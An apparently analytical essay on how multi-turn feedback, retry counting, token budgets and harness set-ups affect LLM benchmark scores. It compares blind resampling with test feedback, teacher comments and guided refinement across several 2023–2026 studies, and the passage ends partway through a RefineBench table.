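Two of the five models got worse, even though the hints came from a model that had the solution. Rontogiannis and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo had trouble remembering earlier changes and returning a complete program. A model that returns only the corrected part can lose credit for everything that worked before. Results vary widely between tasks, so o3-mini's one-point rise is weak evidence of improvement.

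The gains also depended on the interviewer, and most models gained very little when GPT-4o-mini wrote the hints. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether programs met each requirement. It found that even the reference solutions met only 92.6% of the requirements, partly because some datasets were no longer available and partly because it sometimes rejected correct output.

### Measuring the gain

Let c(i, t) be 1 if attempt t at task i is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let N be the number of tasks. The share of tasks solved at least once within K attempts is

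acc@K = (1/N) × Σᵢ max( c(i, 1), …, c(i, K) )

The gain and the normalised gain are then

gain = acc@K − acc@1

normalised gain = (acc@K − acc@1) / (1 − acc@1)

The gain is the number of newly solved tasks divided by the total number of tasks, while the normalised gain divides it by the number of tasks the model failed at first.

The MATH results from Kim and colleagues show how much the choice matters. Their scores are for each turn, not acc@K, but the two should be close because the interviewer sends feedback only when it finds an error.

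| Model | First answer | After two rounds of feedback | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.4% | 55.2% | 29.8 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2% | 34.6% | 26.4 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 8.8% | 34.8% | 26.0 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 63.6% | 19.2 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 30.3% | 48.3% | 18.0 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 30.0% | 17.2 | 0.20 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo has a higher gain than GPT-4o but a lower normalised gain. It repaired 132 of its 459 failures, while GPT-4o repaired 96 of its 278.

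Normalised gain seems the fairer of the two measures, but the comparison still isn't fair. The questions GPT-4o failed are probably harder on average than those GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, because GPT-4o had already solved many of the easier ones. Comparing the models only on questions both failed would help, but it would bring back the selection problems from the previous section unless both models made a new first attempt.

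Normalised gain also becomes unstable when a model starts near the maximum score. On DepthQA, a set of science and technology questions, GPT-4o's factual precision started at 98.7% and rose to 99.7% after one round of feedback and 99.9% after two. The second round added only 0.2 percentage points to precision but raised the normalised gain from 0.77 to 0.92. A table of gains should therefore include the starting scores.

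### Which attempt counts

By definition, acc@K can't fall as K grows. Once a model has solved a task, nothing it does later can take away the credit. Here is an invented run in which a model answers five tasks and then revises every answer twice, whether it was right or wrong:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Any attempt correct | Last attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
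| B | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No |
| C | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Yes | No |
| D | Wrong | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| E | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No | No |
| **Score** | **40%** | **60%** | **40%** | **80%** | **40%** |

If any correct attempt counts, the score doubles from 40% to 80%. If only the last attempt counts, the score stays at 40%, because the model corrected its answer to task D but replaced its correct answer to task B with a wrong one. It also solved task C along the way, but its last answer was wrong.

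Stopping at the first success has the same effect on the score. The harness would end task B after one attempt and tasks C and D after two, so the model would score 80%. The record would contain no spoiled answers because the model would never have a chance to revise a correct one. The score therefore depends partly on the grader, which determines when the model stops.

That is fair for a programmer whose own tests show when to stop. Someone asking for legal advice normally has no such check, so the last answer, or the one the model selects, is a better guide to what they would get.

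The two rules can give very different scores. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models produce 12 successive versions of each answer. From the second turn on, they gave the model an instruction such as "improve it" or "elaborate on each step", whether or not its answer was right. On 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 40.5% of the time on the final turn, but it had solved 92% of the problems on at least one turn.

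The 92% seems to combine runs with five different instructions, which would give the model up to 60 chances at each problem. The percentages may also be too high. A Gemini model graded all 12 answers using the official solution, and it gave Llama's reasoning on the last turn an average of only 3.7 out of 10. It would be surprising if such a small model really solved 40% of these problems. But lenient grading doesn't explain why the two ways of counting differ by more than 50 points.

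The programming results are easier to trust because ordinary tests checked the code. In the runs where later instructions asked for faster code, Claude Sonnet 4 started with a pass rate of 90%. The stronger models' pass rates then fell quickly, often to almost zero by the fourth turn. Claude's acc@12 would still be at least 90%.

### History, turns and tokens

Unusually, Javaji and colleagues showed the model only its previous answer and the instruction on each turn after the first, without the original task. They wanted to find out whether a model could keep improving an answer without reminders. However, some of the collapse in programming performance may have occurred because the model could no longer see the task. A model trying to make code faster might rename a variable that the tests need, and it can't check the task statement.

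Showing the full history avoids this, but the conversation gets longer with every turn, and a model with a small context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) may lose the beginning. Earlier wrong answers also stay in the conversation, which may make the model more likely to repeat them.

The turn limit can change which model comes first. On the MATH questions, Qwen2.5-Math 7B led Llama 3.1 70B by 4.9 points on the first answer, but Llama led by 0.7 points after one round of feedback and by 6.9 after two. There is no reason to think that three attempts is the right number, and a tester could favour either model by choosing the limit. Reporting the score after every turn, as Kim and colleagues do, makes this harder.

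Limiting total tokens instead of turns changes how models compare. With a limit of 60,000 tokens per task, a model that uses 5,000 on each attempt gets 12 attempts, while one that uses 20,000 gets three. A turn limit would give both the same number of attempts but let the second use four times as many tokens. acc@3 scores from different tests may therefore represent very different amounts of computation.

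### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The model makes a move, sees what changes and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The feedback comes from the game itself, and the model has to remember what it has learned over many moves.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two set-ups. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

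ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got this score with the adapter and only 70.3% on the standard set-up. Other leading models have similar gaps:

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
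| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's results table doesn't list the set-up used for each score, but Claude Fable 5.2 presumably scored 97.7% with the adapter. If so, the adapter also changes the ranking, since Claude leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard set-up but trails it by about two with the adapter.

A bigger budget doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run. The amount of reasoning testers allowed also affected its scores far more on the standard set-up, where the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

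OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping the reasoning and compacting the conversation. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

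Both arguments are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The adapter score is more relevant to a developer choosing a model, who will probably use the provider's memory features. The standard score is better for comparing how well models manage with the same simple interface. It would be wrong to credit the whole rise from 7.8% in July to 100% in November to better models. If July's official set-up was close to the current standard one, about 30 of those 92 points come from the change of set-up.

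## How much of the gain comes from trying again?

Even a model that ignores feedback will usually solve more tasks over several turns, because each turn gives it another chance. Attributing a gain to feedback therefore requires knowing how much the score would have risen without it.

### What repetition alone would do

If a model solves a task with probability p each time it tries, and its attempts are independent, it fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. Its chance of solving the task within K attempts is therefore

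1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

The expected acc@K is the average of this over the tasks. Acc@1, which is the average p, isn't enough to calculate it. For example, a model could have an acc@1 of 30% on two different sets of tasks. In the even set, it has a 30% chance on every task. In the split set, it has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts | Even set | Split set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
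| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

With five attempts and no feedback, the model gains 53 points on the even set and 19 on the other, for normalised gains of 0.76 and 0.28. So if two models start with the same score and one gains much more over several turns, that model may simply be less consistent from one attempt to the next. The even set produces the largest rise possible for its average pass rate.

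Under the formula, the expected share of tasks that the model first solves on attempt k is the average of p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, which shrinks as k grows. Papers on feedback often report that most of the gain comes in the first turn or two, but repeated attempts would produce this pattern even without feedback. The second attempt supplies 31% of the ten-attempt gain on the even set and 60% on the split set. In the largest experiment below, with thirteen models and real feedback, it supplied between 30.5% and 58.1%.

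In a conversation, the attempts aren't independent, because the model can usually see what it wrote before. The formula doesn't capture whether seeing earlier attempts helps or hurts, so measuring the effect requires a comparison with blind resampling on the same failed tasks.

### The objection in earlier work

Researchers raised this problem soon after self-correction became popular. Huang and colleagues, whose work Mirzaei (2026) summarises in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found that models often made their answers worse when asked to correct them without being told whether they were right. They also found that reported gains often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which prevented models from changing right answers to wrong ones.

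*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with generating the same total number of programs independently. On 300 programming problems, GPT-4 gained more from varied starting programs than from repeated repairs to the same program. When it wrote ten programs per problem and repaired each failed one once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 independent programs. When it wrote only two and made ten repairs to each failed one, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent programs.

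Models repaired code much better when a person or a stronger model explained the bug. With explanations from a stronger model, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 beat independent sampling at every budget tested. When human programmers explained the bugs to GPT-4, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, also found that multi-turn generation can do worse than single-turn sampling with the same number of samples.

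### Four ways to retry

The most direct test of these explanations is Verma's *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026). Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, attempted the 378 short Python tasks in a benchmark called MBPP+. After a failure, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

- **Blind resampling:** the model gets the original task again and nothing else.
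- **Placebo notice:** it sees its failed program and a message that the program is incorrect.
- **Test feedback:** it sees the failed program, the input that broke it, the expected output and the actual output.
- **Reflection:** it gets the same test feedback and has to explain the failure before rewriting.

Every condition continues from the same first attempts and uses the same amount of randomness. The difference between the first two conditions is therefore the effect of showing the model its own failed program, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of showing it the test results.

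| Model | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo notice | Test feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model gains 18.3 points over its first attempt when it resamples without feedback, but only 12.2 points with test feedback. Comparing test feedback with the first attempt alone would miss this difference. For the 7B model, blind resampling and test feedback are about equal, and reflection's lead of 0.8 points is too small to distinguish from chance.

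The test results themselves added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over the placebo notice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is surprising, because the feedback quoted inputs from the same tests used to mark the next answer. Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every model size. The 1.5B model produced 63,000 tokens with it and 345,000 with reflection.

### Anchoring on the failed attempt

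Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, where a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits instead of looking for another approach. To measure this, Verma compared the text of consecutive programs. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

A retry that reproduces the failed program cannot succeed, so it shouldn't count as another attempt. If half of a model's eight retries do this, the formula should use four.

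Small models seem to do worse because the prompt contains their own failed program, not because it is longer. Verma tested the effect of length by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt, which made no measurable difference. The effect of the failed program also appeared in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the placebo notice lowered scores by 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 6.7 billion, compared with blind resampling.

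The penalty shrank as the model's first-attempt score improved, with a correlation of 0.96 across six configurations. This makes sense, because a good model's failed program is often nearly right and worth editing. But two of the configurations are the same model at different numerical precisions, and the best configuration passed only 71% of the tasks on its first attempt, so the trend is weak evidence about current leading models.

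Stronger models still get stuck. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four programming benchmarks. Of the programs they never fixed, the models returned about 38% unchanged for ten attempts when given only a critique, and about 49% when given the full history. On the hardest benchmark, adding the history lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points.

The same study has the most direct evidence that much of the recovery comes from trying again. For each task, the model wrote five programs before any feedback. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the others had already passed. The models mostly repaired programs for tasks they could already sometimes solve without feedback. The feedback may still have helped, since it is probably easier to use on tasks that are easier to solve.

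### When the content of feedback matters

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found that the content of the feedback did make a difference. The study tested three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and İşcan fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before the main run. It used 290 cases in which a model had failed all eight earlier attempts at a task. The model then made four new attempts under each of five conditions. To succeed, a program had to pass a second set of tests that never appeared in the prompt.

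| What the model saw with the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The generic advice had the same layout and number of bullet points as the test results. Replacing it with the real results raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 26, so the models could evidently use some of the information. But they also solved 26 with no information at all, so the test results seem only to have offset the harm of showing the failed program. The advantage over generic advice also disappeared in a separate sample of 60 cases.

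How much feedback appears to help depends on the number of retries allowed. When the models saw the program and test results, they solved 17 of their eventual 26 cases in the first two rounds, while blind resampling solved only eight in the same rounds. With a limit of two retries, feedback would have looked far better. Some of this lead must be luck, though, because blind resampling produced 4, 4, 7 and 11 new solutions in successive rounds, and the expected number of new solutions per round can't rise when attempts are independent.

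İşcan and Verma both found that blind resampling did at least as well as test feedback for the smallest models. They disagree on whether test results beat a placebo. İşcan used harder tasks than Verma, showed up to six failed tests, and gave the model its best program so far instead of its latest. Any of these differences could have made the test results more useful to the model.

### Telling the model where to edit

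Test results can also guide a repair without the model reading them. Fault localisation compares the lines of a program that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests, and looks for the most suspicious lines. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, scored each line as

s = f / √(F × (f + q))

where F is the number of failing tests, and f and q are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. A line that runs in every failing test and no passing test scores 1.

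Three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters had 16 tries at rewriting only the most suspicious lines of a failed program, usually a single line. They also had 16 tries at rewriting a randomly chosen piece of the same length, and 16 fresh attempts at the whole task. Across 177 failed programs, fresh attempts solved 40 tasks that the targeted edits didn't, and targeted edits solved three that the fresh attempts didn't. With a fourth model, Mistral Small 24B, the corresponding counts were 25 and zero.

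Choosing which lines to edit probably helped somewhat, since 4.3% of the targeted edits worked, compared with 1.1% of the random ones, although the difference wasn't significant for any single model. Fresh attempts worked more often than either, at 10.1%. Gemma 4 26B was the exception, with targeted edits ahead of fresh attempts, but by too little to mean much. Nearly half of the targeted edits restored exactly the text that had been removed, which is another case of anchoring, here on the surrounding code.

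A targeted edit takes about 22 tokens, compared with 371 for a whole program, so 16 edits use roughly as many tokens as one fresh attempt. Together, the 16 edits solved 6.8% of the tasks, fewer than the 10.1% that one fresh attempt solved.

This result counts against small edits, but it doesn't test whether models can learn from an error message, because they were never shown one. Jha also cites an opposite result from Luan and colleagues, who studied systems of several cooperating agents. Intervening where the symptoms appeared repaired 20.15% of 536 failures, compared with 6.90% for rerunning without guidance. The system regenerated everything after the point of intervention, so it could change much more than a model filling a one-line gap.

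Jha also reports a side result that may matter more in practice: 212 of 488 failed programs passed every public test and failed only hidden ones. A repair loop that relies on the public tests wouldn't start on these programs, because none of those tests fail.

### Comparing at equal cost

So far the comparisons have mostly given each method the same number of attempts. But a repair prompt contains the old program and the error message, so one repair costs more than one fresh attempt. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, reports that repair is nevertheless the cheaper strategy, and that it becomes more competitive as models improve. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, four models had either five attempts with error messages or five independent attempts:

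| Model | Repair | Tokens | Resampling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

The token counts aren't a fair comparison. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, so Llama 3.3 70B made only 236 attempts. Resampling appears to have drawn all five programs for every problem, 820 in total, even though the first was usually correct. If so, it used about 280 tokens per attempt, compared with 475 for repair. If resampling had also stopped at the first success and had needed a similar number of attempts, it would have used roughly 66,000 tokens, compared with repair's 112,000. The same calculation also reverses the ranking for the other three models.

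The accuracy results are more interesting but also uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B solved only four more problems with repair than with resampling. In two runs with the same repair prompt, this model had solved 90.9% and 87.8% of the problems after two repairs, so a difference of four problems is within the range of ordinary variation. Arimbur also notes that repair used no randomness while resampling used a lot, so the two methods differed in more than the feedback. The table does support the conclusion that showing these larger models the failed program no longer hurts them much, in line with Verma's trend.

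Error messages also differ in how useful they are. The models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that had failed because of an undefined name, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. The message for an undefined name points to the fault, but a fresh attempt would often avoid that mistake anyway, so these repair rates don't show how much the message contributed.

For mathematics, Mirzaei matched compute more carefully, using 150 questions from each of two benchmarks and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models received no feedback on whether their answers were right. The baseline was to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Mirzaei compared each of the other methods with as many repeated samples as could be generated with the output tokens that method used. These methods included Self-Refine, in which a model criticises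 and rewrites its answer, and Reflexion, in which it reflects on its mistakes and retries.

In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than taking a vote. Methods in which the model inspected its own work scored lower than voting in all 18 of their comparisons, although some of the differences were within the noise. Even at 7B, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting. The original Reflexion lets the model decide whether to retry, but the smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never reflected.

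Someone who doesn't already know the answer can benefit from voting because, unlike acc@K, it doesn't need a grader to pick out the right one.

### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

A model's own criticism adds little, but better criticism might add more. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen open models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model served both as a student, which solves the tasks, and as a teacher, which comments on failed answers, making 169 pairs. Students had up to ten attempts. In the main experiment, the teacher didn't have the answer or the reference solution.

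The benchmarks were Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), Linguini (puzzles about unfamiliar languages) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids). The table gives average acc@10, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

| Condition | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 43.9% (+20.7) | 52.8% (+17.8) | 12.0% (+7.6) | 18.2% (+11.6) |
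| Own feedback | 48.6% (+24.7) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 26.9% (+17.1) |
| Best teacher | 60.5% (+36.9) | 68.7% (+35.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) | 33.2% (+23.1) |

Cupiał and colleagues call the first condition self-refinement, but the prompt also implies that the answer was wrong, without explaining the error. The student sees its previous answer and a request for "a corrected solution" only when that answer was wrong. Going by these figures, between 43% and 56% of the gain with the best teacher would have happened without the teacher's feedback.

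The averages for a model's own feedback combine gains for some models with losses for others. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34% without its own comments to 63% with them, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 68% to 62%. Writing comments gives the model up to 8,192 more tokens per turn to think about the problem, so some of Qwen's improvement could come from the additional computation. On Codeforces, the comments could draw on test results that the student without feedback never got.

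One of the ARC-AGI-1 comparisons is also flawed. Gemma 4 31B solved about 10% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the no-feedback runs and 53% in the own-feedback runs, even though it hadn't received any feedback yet. This model accounts for nearly half of the 8.7-point difference between the two final scores. The gains are a bit more reliable, because each is measured from the first-attempt score in the same runs.

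Each student's "best teacher" is the one it scored highest with, so some of that teacher's advantage is luck. With 512 tasks, a score of 60% varies by about two points by chance, and picking the highest of thirteen equally good teachers would add three or four points at most. That can't explain an advantage of 9 to 17 points over no feedback. Good comments from another model do seem to add something that retrying doesn't, as in the work by Olausson and colleagues.

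### Is it the student or the teacher?

The gains depended much more on the student model than on the teacher. The student alone accounts for about 80% to 96% of the variation in gains between pairs, depending on the benchmark, and the teacher alone accounts for 1% to 13%. For any one student, the gap in acc@10 between its best and worst teacher still averaged 9 to 16 points.

Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the student's ability to act on feedback, but their measure of gain includes the effect of retrying, which also differs between students. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B started at 68% and gained 13 points with an average teacher, while Gemma 4 31B started at 57.5% and gained 34. With no feedback at all, they gained 9 and 27 points respectively, so about 18 points of the 21-point difference between their gains appeared without feedback. A fairer test of the claim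 would first subtract each student's no-feedback gain.

A strong teacher may also be solving part of the problem for the student. Llama 1B solved under 2% of the Codeforces problems without feedback and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher. It's hard to believe that such a small model found these solutions mostly by itself.

To check for this, the researchers had another model judge whether teachers' comments gave away information that made the task trivial, and it flagged at most 5% of them. But the audit covered only Omni-MATH and Linguini, with a single, fairly strong student, Gemma 4 26B. It didn't cover the cases where leaks seem most likely, such as weak students receiving programming advice from a much stronger model. Also, 5% per comment is not negligible when a student can receive nine comments on the same task.

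### Frontier models with and without a signal

Most of these experiments used small, open or older models. The best evidence on frontier models comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. A model could submit up to 999 answers to the same task, with a total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens.

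In one condition, the reply to each submission was only "Your answer has been saved". In the other, the model was told whether its answer was correct (or given a partial score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Neither condition included an explanation of what was wrong. A separate model ended a run if it detected at least three equivalent submissions in a row.

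| Benchmark | Gain without a signal | Gain with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 |

These are points gained between the first submission and the end of the run. The signal made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so its figures are very rough.

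In both conditions, a run got credit if any of its submissions was correct. The 9.3 points without a signal therefore mean that a correct answer appeared among the submissions, not that the model could identify it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores without a signal fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to stay with a correct solution.

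On Humanity's Last Exam, the large difference between the conditions is probably also due at least partly to retrying. The sample left out multiple-choice questions, so models couldn't simply work through the options. But being told "incorrect" can still lead a model to make more distinct attempts, even though the word contains no advice about the problem. Without that signal, 98% of the runs ended because the model kept repeating itself.

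The researchers also used the same data to compare one long run with ten shorter, independent runs under the same total token limit. With ten runs, the share of tasks solved rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The single run often stopped long before its limit, so the ten runs may have used more tokens in total. Still, starting afresh clearly helped frontier models on some tasks.

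Starting again was less useful for the newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, and so did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. These tasks involve code and tools, and a model that starts again has to redo work it had already finished.

### Results from autumn 2026

Some more recent results are more favourable to feedback. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), models propose recurring patterns, and a system keeps those that pass its checks. The appendix compares full feedback with independent proposals, using about the same number of tokens. Feedback improved average scores for Qwen3.5, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In another condition, models saw their earlier proposals without any results. Full feedback did better than this for Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2 and nearly tied with it for the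 other two. So for Kimi-K3, most of the benefit may come from seeing its earlier proposals. Each condition had only three runs per model, which isn't many for separating such effects.

*AREX-2* (2026) describes a research agent that decides whether to accept an answer, refine it or start again. On BrowseComp, which tests finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, its accuracy rose from 64.8% with an average of 47 turns to 84.0% with 143, without feedback on whether its answers were correct. Its predecessor scored over 12 points lower with a similar number of turns, so the number of turns alone doesn't explain the result, and the newer agent had learned to use them better. Before crediting the gain to reflection, one would still want to compare the long runs with a vote among three shorter ones.

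Even perfectly accurate feedback may not be enough. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) had models revise text to meet constraints such as an exact length, then allowed up to 24 more revisions on 144 cases selected from those still failing after eight. Only 12 succeeded, while 19 filled the context window. The models were evidently stuck by then, because if each further revision had even a 5% chance of working, about 70% of the cases would have succeeded.

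### Why the results differ

One way to compare these studies is to divide the gain without informative feedback by the gain with it. A ratio of 100% means that informative feedback added nothing.

| Study | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, 1.5B to 7B models | Blind resampling | Failed test | 110% to 150% |
| İşcan, 0.5B to 1.5B models | Blind resampling | Up to six failed tests | 100% |
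| Arimbur, 8B to 70B models | Independent samples | Error message | 74% to 132% |
| Cupiał and colleagues, 1B to 120B models | Request for a correction | Best teacher's comments | 43% to 56% |
| McFadyen and colleagues, frontier models | Repeated submission, no signal | Right or wrong | 37% to 81% |

The ratio tends to fall as the models get stronger, but size isn't the only thing that changes from row to row. Verma's models with 7 billion parameters or fewer were bad at escaping their own mistakes, though this hurt their results less when their first attempts were better. Arimbur's smallest model likewise has the highest ratio in that study. These results are reasonable evidence that ability has an effect within a single experiment. Comparing the first row with the last is riskier because the feedback and the tasks are completely different.

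The type of task matters because starting again discards earlier work. For a ten-line function, little is lost, and a fresh attempt might use a better algorithm. For a long software project, a fresh attempt throws away hours of work, most of which may have been correct. The programming experiments with small models all used short functions or classes, the setting that most favours blind resampling.

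Which method does better can also depend on the budget. In İşcan's study, feedback was ahead after two retries but level after four. In the institute's study, ten short runs overtook one long run at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. A paper that reports a single budget could therefore favour either method, depending on the budget chosen.

The last difference is the control, which probably makes feedback look better than it should in the two bottom rows. The students of Cupiał and colleagues could see their failed answer even when they got no comments, and so could the frontier models that got no signal. Anchoring on that answer may have held both groups back. In Verma's three main runs with Qwen models, blind resampling beat a placebo notice by 2 to 7 points. If the same were true for the thirteen students, the best teachers' advantage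 of 9 to 17 points over no feedback would shrink to between 2 and 15 points over a fresh start. The teachers' comments would still account for some of the gain, but on some benchmarks it might not be much.

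## How much of the answer does the feedback give away?

If a score rises more with feedback than with plain retries, something in the feedback must have helped. The model may have used the feedback to work out its mistake, or the feedback may have contained most of the answer.

### What a guesser gains from "wrong"

Even feedback that consists only of the word "wrong" reveals information about the answer. On a question with four equally likely options, a guesser who knows nothing about the subject has a 25% chance of being right on the first turn. Each "wrong" rules out an option, so the chance of having found the answer rises to 50% by the second turn, 75% by the third and 100% by the fourth. With blind resampling, the guesser might repeat a wrong guess, and the figures would be 25%, 44%, 58% and 68%. With feedback, the guesser would have a perfect normalised gain on a benchmark of such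 questions without learning anything about the subject.

There is a general limit on this effect. Let p be the probability of the most likely answer before any feedback, which is the best chance that a blind guess can have. Let M be the number of possible feedback records, where a record is everything the harness has revealed by the time the guesser gives its final answer. Then

chance of success with feedback ≤ M × p

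The bound holds because a guessing strategy assigns one final answer to each possible record, so it can end in at most M different answers. The guesser succeeds only if one of these is correct. Each answer is correct with probability at most p, so the chance that one of them is correct is at most M × p. Picking a strategy at random doesn't help, because the average success rate of several strategies can't exceed that of the best one.

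In the four-option example, the loop stops at the first right answer. By the fourth turn there are four possible records: right on the first, second or third attempt, or wrong on all three. The limit is therefore 4 × 25%, or 100%, which the guesser reaches.

The limit is much more useful when there are many possible answers. Here it is for a question with 1,000 equally likely answers and one round of feedback:

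| Feedback before the final answer | Possible records | Highest chance for a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| The same message every time | 1 | 0.1% |
| Right or wrong | 2 | 0.2% |
| Number of tests passed, out of 20 | 21 | 2.1% |
| Ten yes-or-no verdicts | 1,024 | 100% |

Each further round multiplies the number of possible feedback records, so five rounds of a score out of 20 allow 21⁵ records, or about four million. A free-text comment can take so many forms that the formula sets no practical limit.

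The formula limits guessing, but not reasoning that the model could do unaided. Suppose a model must solve 17x = 4,471, where x is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. A guesser told only "wrong" has at most a 0.2% chance of finding x, but a model that made a slip in its first division can divide again and get 263. A rise above the limit must therefore come from something other than the information in the messages, but a rise below it could come from either.

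### RefineBench: naming the failed criteria

The ten verdicts in the table are roughly what a model can learn from one round of RefineBench. The benchmark's 1,000 problems come from essay tests at South Korean universities, the California bar exam, Stanford statistics problems and other sources. Nearly half are in mathematics or statistics. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models for up to five turns. GPT-4.1 checked each answer against about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

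In guided refinement, the message turns the failed criteria into instructions, while in self-refinement it gives no hint of what is wrong. These are the pass rates for six of the models:

| Model | First answer | Self-refinement, turn 5 | Guided, turn 2 | Guided, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
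| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 43.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 30.1% |

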